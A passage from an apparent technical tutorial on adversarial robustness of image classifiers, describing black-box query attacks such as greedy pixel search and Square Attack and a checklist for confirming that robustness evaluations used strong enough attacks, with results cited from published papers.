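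The four-pixel example has a gradient of (−2, 1, 3, 5), and its three free pixels can range over 0 to 0.12, 0.40 to 0.60 and 0.87 to 1.00. If the search starts with all three at their upper limits, the linear gain is −0.01. Moving pixel 1 to its lower limit raises the gain to 0.23, so the search keeps that change. Moving pixel 2 down would reduce the gain to 0.03, and moving pixel 3 down would reduce it to −0.16, so the search rejects both. The search finds the best feasible image in four queries, without using the gradient.

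The example tries only the limits because, as with the sign step, a nearly linear loss is highest with almost every free value at a limit. The search then has only two options for each value. A jump from one limit to the other also changes the model's output the most, which makes its effect easier to measure. But the search can't reach the peaks inside the range that a large budget allows.

Trying one value at a time is slow on real images. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so this would take 150,529 queries even if the loss were perfectly linear. Practical attacks either change a few influential pixels or change many values together.

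### Greedy search over pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, took the first route. Their search begins with a random tenth of the pixel locations and repeats three steps for up to 150 rounds:

1. Change each candidate pixel on its own and query the probability of the correct class.
2. Alter the five pixels whose test changes lowered that probability the most.
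3. Take the pixels in a small square around each of those five as the next candidates.

This is looser than strict hill climbing because the change tested in step 1 differs in size from the change made in step 2, and the attack never checks that altering all five pixels together helped. The printed algorithm also puts the highest probabilities first and takes the top five, which would select the least useful pixels, so the sorting is worth checking when reimplementing the attack.

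The attack keeps pixels valid by wrapping values around to the other end of the range instead of clipping them. It multiplies each chosen value by 1.5 on the normalised scale, and if the result passes a limit, it adds or subtracts the full width of the range. With a range of −1 to 1, a value of 0.8 becomes 1.2 and then −0.8. This can turn a bright pixel dark, so the attack limits only how many pixels it changes.

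On CIFAR-10, the attack raised one network's error from 11.65% to 97.63% by changing 3.75% of the pixels on average. On ImageNet, it raised another network's error from 58.27% to 93.59% by changing 0.43% of the pixels. Excluding images that the networks already got wrong, the attack fooled them on about 97% of the CIFAR-10 images and 85% of the ImageNet images.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan give running times instead of query counts, but changing 3.75% of a CIFAR-10 image takes about eight rounds, or at most roughly 3,500 queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives 17,000 queries and a 70% success rate for the same method on CIFAR-10, so it probably describes a different setting.

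### Hill climbing over directions

*Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses hill climbing to choose the direction of a single step. Every candidate image has the form x + ε · sign(v), where v starts as the gradient. The attack makes a new candidate by picking ten entries of v at random and rotating them in pairs by some angle. It tries up to 360 angles, accepts the first candidate that lowers the probability of the correct class, and fails if none does.

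Only the signs of v affect the image. Rotating the pair (3, 1) by 10 degrees gives about (3.1, 0.5), which leaves the image unchanged and wastes a query. Rotating it by 30 degrees gives about (3.1, −0.6), which moves one value from +ε to −ε. The attack therefore searches perturbations at the limits of the budget, flipping at most ten values at a time.

On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the attack succeeded on 96.21% of images, compared with 44.63% for the single gradient step and 92.21% for repeated sign steps. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet with ε = 0.03, it succeeded on 98.91%, compared with 100% for repeated sign steps. None of the models had defenses. The printed algorithm never clips images to the valid pixel range. If the code doesn't either, the MNIST figure is probably too high, because most MNIST pixels are already black or white.

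On the ImageNet subset, success fell from 98.91% to 73.20% when Luo and colleagues started from a different model's gradient. Images in this subset that the single gradient step had failed to break took 682 search iterations on average, and each iteration can use from one to 360 queries.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made hill climbing much cheaper by changing a whole square of pixels with each query. Under L∞, the attack starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of each stripe set at random to +ε or −ε. It then repeats four steps:

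1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, add either +2ε or −2ε to every value in the square.
3. Clip the result to the norm budget and to [0, 1].
4. Keep the new image if it improves the margin loss.

Adding 2ε to a value and then clipping always takes it to its upper limit, and subtracting 2ε and clipping takes it to its lower limit. Every proposal is therefore a feasible image with all its values at their limits.

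The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as APGD's steps do. For ImageNet the first square covers 5% of the image, and the attack halves this share eight times during 10,000 queries. On a 224 × 224 image, the squares have these sizes:

| From query | Side of the square, in pixels |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 35 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 200 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 6 |
| 6,000 | 4 |
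| 8,000 | 3 |

Square perturbations work well against convolutional networks, whose first layer slides a small filter across the image. A filter responds most strongly when the changed pixels cover its whole window. With 36 pixels to change and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square fully covers 16 filter positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle covers 14, and scattered pixels usually cover none.

Using the same sign throughout a channel helps because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. If the gradient is the same for all 625 values of one colour in a 25 × 25 square, a single sign changes a linear loss, up or down, by 625 times as much as changing one value would. Independent random signs mostly cancel, so they typically change the loss by only about 20 times as much.

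Andriushchenko and colleagues tested both choices on a ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. On average, changing random pixels with independent signs took 401 queries, changing squares with independent signs took 153, and changing squares with one sign per channel took 73.

If the gradient alternates in sign like a chessboard, a square with an even side doesn't change a linear loss, whichever sign it takes. The paper's convergence proof therefore covers a variant with independent signs and no clipping, rather than the attack itself. It guarantees only that the gradient becomes small at some point during the run.

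The main comparison used 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05. An attack succeeded if it produced any wrong class within 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the failure rate and the average number of queries for successful attacks. Bandits estimates gradients from queries and reuses information from earlier steps, while SignHunter flips the signs of whole horizontal bands.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
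| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957 | 1.4%, 727 | 2.0%, 394 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 0.1%, 129 | 0.3%, 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |

On VGG-16 the median was a single query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. These were ordinary models with no defence, and ε = 0.05 is about 13 grey levels, so the results show how few queries the attack needs in this setting but are only weak evidence about hardened models.

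### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker can also use queries to estimate the gradient and then run the ordinary projected update. The direct way is to raise and lower one value by a small amount h and compare the losses:

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h in value i) − L(x − h in value i)) / 2h

Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per pixel value. For a 224 × 224 colour image, one gradient takes 2 × 224 × 224 × 3 = 301,056 queries, and a 20-step attack needs about six million. Ilyas and colleagues mention a commercial service that charged more than $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that price, a single gradient would cost more than $700. With full access to the model, one forward and one backward pass give the same gradient.

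*ZOO* (2017) reduced the number of queries per step by estimating and updating only a small batch of pixel values at a time. Ilyas and colleagues instead changed all the values at once. They added a random noise pattern to the image, subtracted the same pattern from the original, and queried both results. Their gradient estimate is the sum of many patterns, each multiplied by the difference in score it caused.

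The gradient is again (−2, 1, 3, 5), and the patterns use only ±1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The pattern (1, 1, −1, 1) changes the loss at a rate of −2 + 1 − 3 + 5 = 1, and the pattern (−1, 1, 1, 1) at a rate of 2 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 11. Multiplying each pattern by its rate and adding the results gives (−10, 12, 10, 12), which has the right sign for every pixel and took four queries to compute instead of eight.

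The estimate is far less accurate on a real image. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive its expected cosine similarity to the true gradient when the attacker learns only whether each of q random directions raises or lowers the objective. For an image with d values, the similarity is close to √(2q/(πd)). Fifty directions on a 224 × 224 colour image give about 0.015, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient. If the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed, a small sign step along this estimate gains about 1.5% as much as an exact one. But it uses about 50 queries, while the exact step needs 301,056, so it gains more than 80 times as much per query.

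Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, using 50 noise patterns per step and aiming for a randomly chosen wrong class. They succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Using only the predicted label, they succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. These figures are not comparable with Square Attack's, because reaching one particular class is much harder than reaching any wrong class.

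The published update clips the image to the norm budget but not to the valid pixel range, so a reimplementation has to add that clip. If the model accepts only 8-bit images, rounding can also remove the noise, whose standard deviation of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level. When the current image is on whole levels, rounding removes about 95% of the changes. Proposals that move pixels to the limits of a budget of several levels don't have this problem.

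### Results from 2025 and 2026

Square Attack is still a strong baseline. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares it with the paper's own attack, RIBA, which learns a mean and a spread for each value of the change, along with a small network that predicts how well a change will work. RIBA keeps each image feasible by adding ε · tanh(δ) and clipping to [0, 1]. The table gives the success rate, then the average and median number of queries for successful attacks.

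| Model and budget | Square Attack | RIBA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 100%, 147, 67 | 100%, 107, 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 99.6%, 221, 31 | 99.2%, 239, 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | 99.9%, 204, 102 | 100%, 311, 79 |

Square Attack's Inception-v3 figures are close to those from 2019. Its median is three times higher on ViT-B/16, a transformer, and Krone and colleagues suggest that the starting stripes work poorly on transformers.

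They also found that the objective matters as much here as it does for gradient ascent. Using the difference between log-probabilities instead of probabilities cut RIBA's average from 579 queries to 107. This objective is the logit margin again, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura et al., 2025) replaces the squares with patches of similar colour. Its hill climber starts with every value at +ε and flips one patch in one colour channel at a time. On 19 ImageNet models, most of them hardened, with ε = 4/255 and 1,000 queries, it beat the best of four older attacks by an average of 2.1 percentage points. On one hardened ResNet-50, its success rate was 50.16%, compared with 46.70% for Square Attack. These rates overstate what the search achieved because they include images that the model misclassified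 before the attack.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) also tries to confuse query attacks. Its defense keeps the predicted class the same but adjusts the probabilities the model returns. For example, a change to the image might reduce the true lead of the correct class from 0.40 to 0.38 while the reported lead rises to 0.41. A hill climber would then reject the change even though it helps the attack. The underlying classifier is as easy to fool as before, so a tester with full access should run the search on the original logits.

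*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) defends a model by multiplying its logits by a random factor, which can make a useless change to the image look like an improvement. The DLR loss should resist this defense because rescaling the logits doesn't change it. An attacker can compute the loss from the logarithms of the probabilities the model returns.

### Why a tester with full access should run one

When the gradient is good, gradient attacks usually need far fewer model runs than attacks that use only the model's output. But output-only attacks still work when the gradients are useless, so they are worth running even when gradients are available. This is why AutoAttack includes Square Attack.

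Andriushchenko and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They attacked an MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes, but measured the size of their own changes in L2. The table gives the model's robust accuracy.

| L2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | SignHunter | Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
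| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

PGD made a very weak model look fairly robust, and 100 restarts only partly corrected the error. SignHunter did worse, although it doesn't compute gradients. It spreads its L2 budget evenly, so a budget of 2.5 changes each of the 784 pixels by only 0.09. Avoiding gradients doesn't help if the changes an attack proposes are badly matched to the norm.

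Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's earlier results contain a similar warning. On four networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, the one-step gradient attack produced no adversarial images. Greedy search raised the error on the same networks to between 66% and 98%. Either the gradients were useless or the code computed them wrongly, and a tester would want to know in both cases.

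When hill climbing finds an adversarial image from a starting image where gradient ascent failed, the gradients were misleading or the ascent was badly set up. Comparing the objective's value at the two final images helps to find the cause. If the hill climber's image has the higher value, gradient ascent failed to maximize the objective. If it has the lower value, gradient ascent increased the objective effectively, but the objective was a poor stand-in for misclassification, as cross-entropy can be.

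Given enough computation, Square Attack can also compete with white-box attacks on models whose gradients are usable. On Mądry's MNIST model under L∞, it reduced robust accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box result at the time. It used 50 restarts of 20,000 queries, or up to a million model runs per image. Krone and colleagues found that RIBA and PGD each succeeded on 18% of images against a strongly defended CIFAR-10 model, but they tested only 100 images, too few to distinguish attacks that differ by a few points.

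For a routine test, a single run of 5,000 to 10,000 queries on the images on which gradient ascent failed is a reasonable start. If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, 5,000 queries take as long as 25 PGD runs of 100 steps. On a randomised model, the search needs to average several queries for each proposal. Otherwise it may accept a change because of one lucky output and then reject better changes that score lower.

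## Checking whether an attack was run well

A high robust accuracy can mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise anyone who designs a defence to try as hard as possible to show that it doesn't work. Their 2019 checklist sorts evaluation mistakes by severity. The worst include stating imprecisely what the attacker may do, not tailoring an attack to the defence, omitting accuracy on unaltered images, and reporting results that fail basic sanity tests. They call the list neither necessary nor sufficient, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy every item.

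Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) write in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that researchers mostly neglected this advice because it takes work to apply. They count 13 later defences with overstated robustness, and they turned six common failures into tests that a program can run on each image.

| What goes wrong | Automatic test | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gradient is missing | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component in the backward pass |
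| The loss is erratic | At 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over several points or runs |
| The code discards a success | The last image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image |
| The run stops too early | The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total gain in the loss | Take more steps or longer ones |
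| The attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools the simplified model that supplied the gradients, but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the objective |
| The attack is stuck | It fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the objective |

The first two tests need only about ten images and come before the full attack. The next three come after it, and the last is for attacks that still fail for no known reason. A run that passes all six may still be too weak, because the tests detect only known kinds of failure.

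### 1. Reload the saved image

The tester should load each adversarial image from its file, compare it with the original and run the model on it. For ε = 8/255 and a pixel mask M, the checks are:

```
d = saved − original          # signed whole numbers
largest |d| where M = 1       # 8 or less
largest |d| where M = 0       # exactly 0
model(saved) ≠ y              # for every image counted as a success
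```

Subtracting the original image from the adversarial one requires signed numbers, because 100 − 108 gives 248 in unsigned 8-bit arithmetic. A normalisation error can show up in this difference as a change far above or below the budget. The tester should also compare the saved file with the image in memory, because saving to 8 bits can hide invalid pixel values. For example, a value of 1.2 on a 0-to-1 scale becomes 306 when multiplied by 255, and some software wraps this around to 50, turning a pixel that was too bright into a dark one.

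The label y needs checking too. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes an evaluation whose attack pushed each image away from the model's own prediction instead of the true label. When the prediction was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. Using the true label drastically lowered robust accuracy.

### 2. Plot the loss at every step

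The loss should mostly rise and then level off. If it is flat from the start, the gradient may have vanished. If it often falls, Carlini and colleagues suggest a smaller step size. If it is still rising at the end, the run was too short.

If the best loss so far rises from 0.20 to 3.20 and gains 0.06 of that in the last ten steps, those steps account for 2% of the total rise, so the run fails the 1% test in the table. A ten-step run fails whenever the loss rises at all, because its last ten steps are the whole run. One such run, on a defence that combines several networks, was in fact too short. Ten steps of PGD left 48% of the images correctly classified, and 100 steps left none.

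A smooth curve does not show how robust the model is. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* compares three copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing pictures. One was trained normally and the other two partly on PGD images, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| PGD images, ε = 0.1 | 73.0% | 8.4% |
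| PGD images, ε = 0.2 | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two robust networks had similar loss curves, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440. The study concludes that the number of steps before a model fails separates levels of robustness, but loss curves do not. However, it recorded the curves at ε = 0.1, where the two networks are almost equally robust, so similar curves are expected. The 60-point gap between the networks appears only at ε = 0.2.

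The abstract also describes the networks as similar in gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps. The detailed results contradict this, with first-step averages of 0.758 and 0.198. The less aligned network was more robust, so steady gradients don't indicate robustness either.

The number of steps to failure separated the ordinary network, which mostly failed after one step, from the two robust networks. It can't have differed much between the robust networks at ε = 0.1, because about 85% and 89% of their correctly classified images survived the attack. The measure is more useful for judging the attack than for comparing networks, because if images are still failing in the last few steps, a longer run will probably break more.

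### 3. Add steps and restarts

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success rate stays the same. With ε = 8/255 and steps of one grey level, they expect attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though one model needed a million.

Logit pairing shows what a tester can miss by keeping an attack's default settings. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained models to give similar logits to pairs of images. Pairing each image with its adversarial version raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9% in their tests. They also proposed two methods that need less computation. Clean logit pairing uses pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

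Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own models with the methods that need less computation and attacked them with stronger settings in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with ε = 0.3.

| Training | 40 steps of 0.01, 1 start | 200 steps of 0.2, 1 start | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
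| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD images only | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The methods that needed less computation had given the loss many separate peaks, and on some images PGD succeeded only from a lucky starting point. The attack in the last column used up to two million gradients per image, but a tester could have seen the problem after 200. Changing the step size and the number of steps lowered the accuracy of the two weak models by more than 30 points and that of the robust model by only 2.5.

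The version with adversarial pairs kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST, so it may provide some real robustness. But Mosbach and colleagues note that another group reduced the accuracy of a released ImageNet model to 0.6%.

### 4. Compare one step with many, and small budgets with large ones

A many-step attack can reach every image that a one-step attack can, so it should succeed on at least as many. If it succeeds on fewer, it is probably stuck at a poor local maximum or using an unsuitable step size. In the network-traffic test described earlier, ten steps of 0.01 did worse than one step of ε because they left most of the budget unused.

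Raising the perturbation budget ε should never increase robust accuracy, because every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. If accuracy goes up, the attack at the larger budget missed adversarial images that the attack at the smaller budget found. An attacker can reuse successful images from smaller budgets at larger ones, which guarantees that measured accuracy never rises with ε. This also hides any such failures, so the tester should look at the separate runs first.

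A flat curve can be a warning too. It often means that the step size stayed fixed while the budget grew.

### 5. Remove the budget

With ε = 1 and no mask, the attacker can turn a picture into any other picture, including one that the model correctly assigns to another class, so accuracy should fall to about zero. At ε = 0.5 or more, the attacker can turn every picture into the uniform grey square described earlier. A deterministic model gives that square only one label, so its true accuracy under attack cannot exceed 10% on a ten-class test set with equal classes. With a mask, accuracy may stay well above zero, because part of the picture never changes.

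Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a perturbation budget on ten images for each of six published robust models. The attack failed on two to five of the ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable.

That conclusion seems too strong. An unlimited attack moves much farther from the original image than one with ε = 8/255, so it can get stuck at local maxima that the smaller attack never reaches. On Carmon2019, one of the six models, several different attacks give robust accuracies of about 60% to 62%. The unlimited attack's failure is a reason to try other objectives, but it doesn't show that the original figure was wrong, or by how much.

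### 6. Compare with attacks that ignore the gradient

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust. Square Attack, random noise, and adversarial images crafted on another model can expose it. If any of them fools the model on images where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack was too weak.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

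"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three ways a defence can make gradients unreliable for an attack. Some defences contain a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, with a one for every tenth that the value exceeds. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the encoding unchanged, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Other defences are random, so a gradient computed on one run may not be right for the next. A third group passes the image through a network many times, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

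The table shows one defence of each kind, all tested with ε = 0.031. Random resizing was tested on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Repair to the attack | Published robust accuracy | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Use a smooth ramp for the encoding in the backward pass | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Average gradients over many random versions | 32.8% | 0% |
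| PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model | Treat the cleaning as if it changed nothing in the backward pass | 46% | 9% |

The first and third repairs are the same technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It runs the real defence in the forward pass and uses a differentiable approximation of it only in the backward pass. Because the resulting gradient is approximate, the attack usually needs more steps.

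The thermometer paper's own results included a sign that its white-box attack was weak. Images crafted on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Under the repaired attack, the model was less accurate than one that used only adversarial training, which kept 47%.

A defence can pass these comparisons and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treat Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs of masking as a conclusive test. The signs are that a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation fails, random noise succeeds where gradients fail, and allowing a larger perturbation doesn't help. Athalye and colleagues had said that the signs may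 not cover every case.

Comparing an attack with adversarial images made on an ordinary network is still useful for new defences. AutoAttack's version for random models left the randomised classifier of Habibi and colleagues with 76.63% accuracy, while images made on an ordinary network left it with 70.59%, so AutoAttack probably missed adversarial images too.

### 7. Attack a model that must fail

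The same attack code should reduce an undefended model's accuracy to about zero. Carlini and colleagues also suggest switching off parts of the defence. For example, if the attack still fails when a randomised defence uses one fixed random value, the attack is probably faulty.

Zimmermann and colleagues make this test much more specific by planting an adversarial image in the defended model itself. For each test image, the procedure is:

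1. Keep every layer of the model except the last.
2. Draw random images from well inside the norm budget and from its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups, placing the original image with the inner group.
4. Run the attack on this two-class model.

Every image from the edge now has a different label from the original, so an adversarial image must exist. A good attack should find one for at least 95% of test images. The tester also tries about as many random images as the attack uses queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

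The original attacks failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. One attack found the planted images only 4% of the time. Its code had left batch normalisation in training mode, so the model's behaviour changed while the attack ran. With those layers frozen and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted images every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

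The test missed the evaluation that used the wrong labels, because the new two-class model always classifies the original image correctly. The test checks the attack but not how the surrounding code calls it.

### 8. Try a second implementation

Two implementations of the same attack can behave very differently. Pintor and colleagues found in 2021 that PGD in four popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last image even when an earlier one had succeeded. On one defence, this discarded successful attacks on 23% of the test images. AutoAttack had a related problem in transfer tests. When it failed on the model it was attacking, it returned the original image instead of the altered one, which might still have fooled another model.

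AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compares attacks and their implementations. Its main score, optimality, measures how close an attack comes to the best result that any tested attack achieved, across all budgets. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports AttackBench results for 102 attacks on nine networks. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. The original APGD code also did well, so the weakness lies in ART's version. A tester can avoid the problem by running the chosen library on a model whose robust accuracy is known and checking that the results match.

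AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, so it gives no guidance on Square Attack or other query methods.

### 9. Run AutoAttack

AutoAttack gives every tester the same strong baseline with no settings to choose. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks:

- APGD on cross-entropy, run once;
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, run against nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, run against nine wrong classes;
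- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This rule matters when attacks succeed on different images. If 60% of the images withstand one attack and 55% withstand another, perhaps only 48% withstand both, and 48% is the figure to report.

The 2020 audit covered over 50 models from 35 papers, including the 49 deterministic models mentioned at the start. For 13 of those 49, AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy by more than 10 points. It failed to lower the published figure for only one model, where it left 52.84% robust accuracy, compared with a published 52.81% from an attack that used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

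None of the four attacks would have been enough alone. One CIFAR-10 defence still classified 89.48% of images correctly under cross-entropy APGD, but none under the DLR version. The table lists how often each attack brought accuracy below the published figure, and the furthest it fell behind the best of the four.

| Attack | Beat the published figure | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
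| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49, including all 9 on MNIST | 70 points |

AutoAttack also gave lower figures in all nine tests of randomised models, by more than 10 points in seven.

Habibi and colleagues describe standard AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard as the common way to evaluate deterministic CIFAR models in 2026. RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed when Square Attack beats the gradient attacks, and AutoAttack prints warnings about randomness and zero gradients. Pintor and colleagues point out that the flag can miss flawed evaluations, since a query attack like Square Attack may fail too.

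### 10. Adapt the attack to the defence

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for a new defence. Its code is public and its settings are fixed, so a designer can adjust a defence, even unintentionally, until AutoAttack fails. A defence may also contain parts that AutoAttack's four attacks do not handle.

For example, compressing each image as a JPEG before classifying it blocks the gradient, so Pintor and colleagues could run APGD only on the model without that step and then test the resulting images on the full defence. The defence's accuracy on these images was 51% when APGD used the cross-entropy loss and 70% when it used the DLR loss. When they used BPDA to approximate the gradient through the compression and maximised the model's confidence in the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 1%.

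The DLR loss can fail even though it usually resists gradient masking. One defence in the same tests gives the classes almost equal scores on unfamiliar images, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small. Against this defence, APGD left 20% of the images correctly classified with the DLR loss but 2% with cross-entropy.

An attack on a defence that rejects suspicious images must also avoid being rejected. Zimmermann and colleagues re-tested one such defence, whose original evaluation had not accounted for its detector. Their attack also made the image's internal features resemble those of an ordinary picture, and robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

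An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that almost no papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, while nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all 13 defences they selected from leading conferences. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

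In "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses", Tramèr et al. usually used simpler attacks than those in the papers that proposed the defences. They attacked the whole defence wherever possible, looked for the one or two parts that mattered, and chose a loss whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. They added complexity only when plain gradient ascent failed.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. The indicators in the opening table automate much of the diagnosis, but Pintor and colleagues also leave it to a person to choose a new objective. A tester who lacks the time to design one should say so next to the result, because robust accuracy from AutoAttack alone is much weaker evidence for an unusual defence than for ordinary adversarial training.

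### A worked reading

The defence k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Its paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031. Croce and Hein measured the following on 10,000 test images:

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
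| FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |

FAB broke no images, which suggests that its gradients were useless here. Square Attack beat the better APGD run by 11.9 points, so at least 1,190 images have adversarial versions that this run missed, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. The combined figure is lower than Square Attack's because the gradient attacks broke 194 images that the random search missed. Neither kind of attack found every adversarial image, so 18.50% is probably still too high.

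The loss changes erratically because a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs the defence keeps. The defence failed the test for erratic loss on all ten images that Pintor and colleagues tried.

The revised attack averaged the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the image at each step, ran for more steps and returned the best image it found. On 100 test images, this cut robust accuracy from 67% under the original attack to 9%. Two of the indicators still fired on some images, so a better attack might reduce accuracy further. With only 100 images, sampling error alone could move the 9% figure by about five points, but it is close to the 8.0% reached by the longer random search mentioned earlier.
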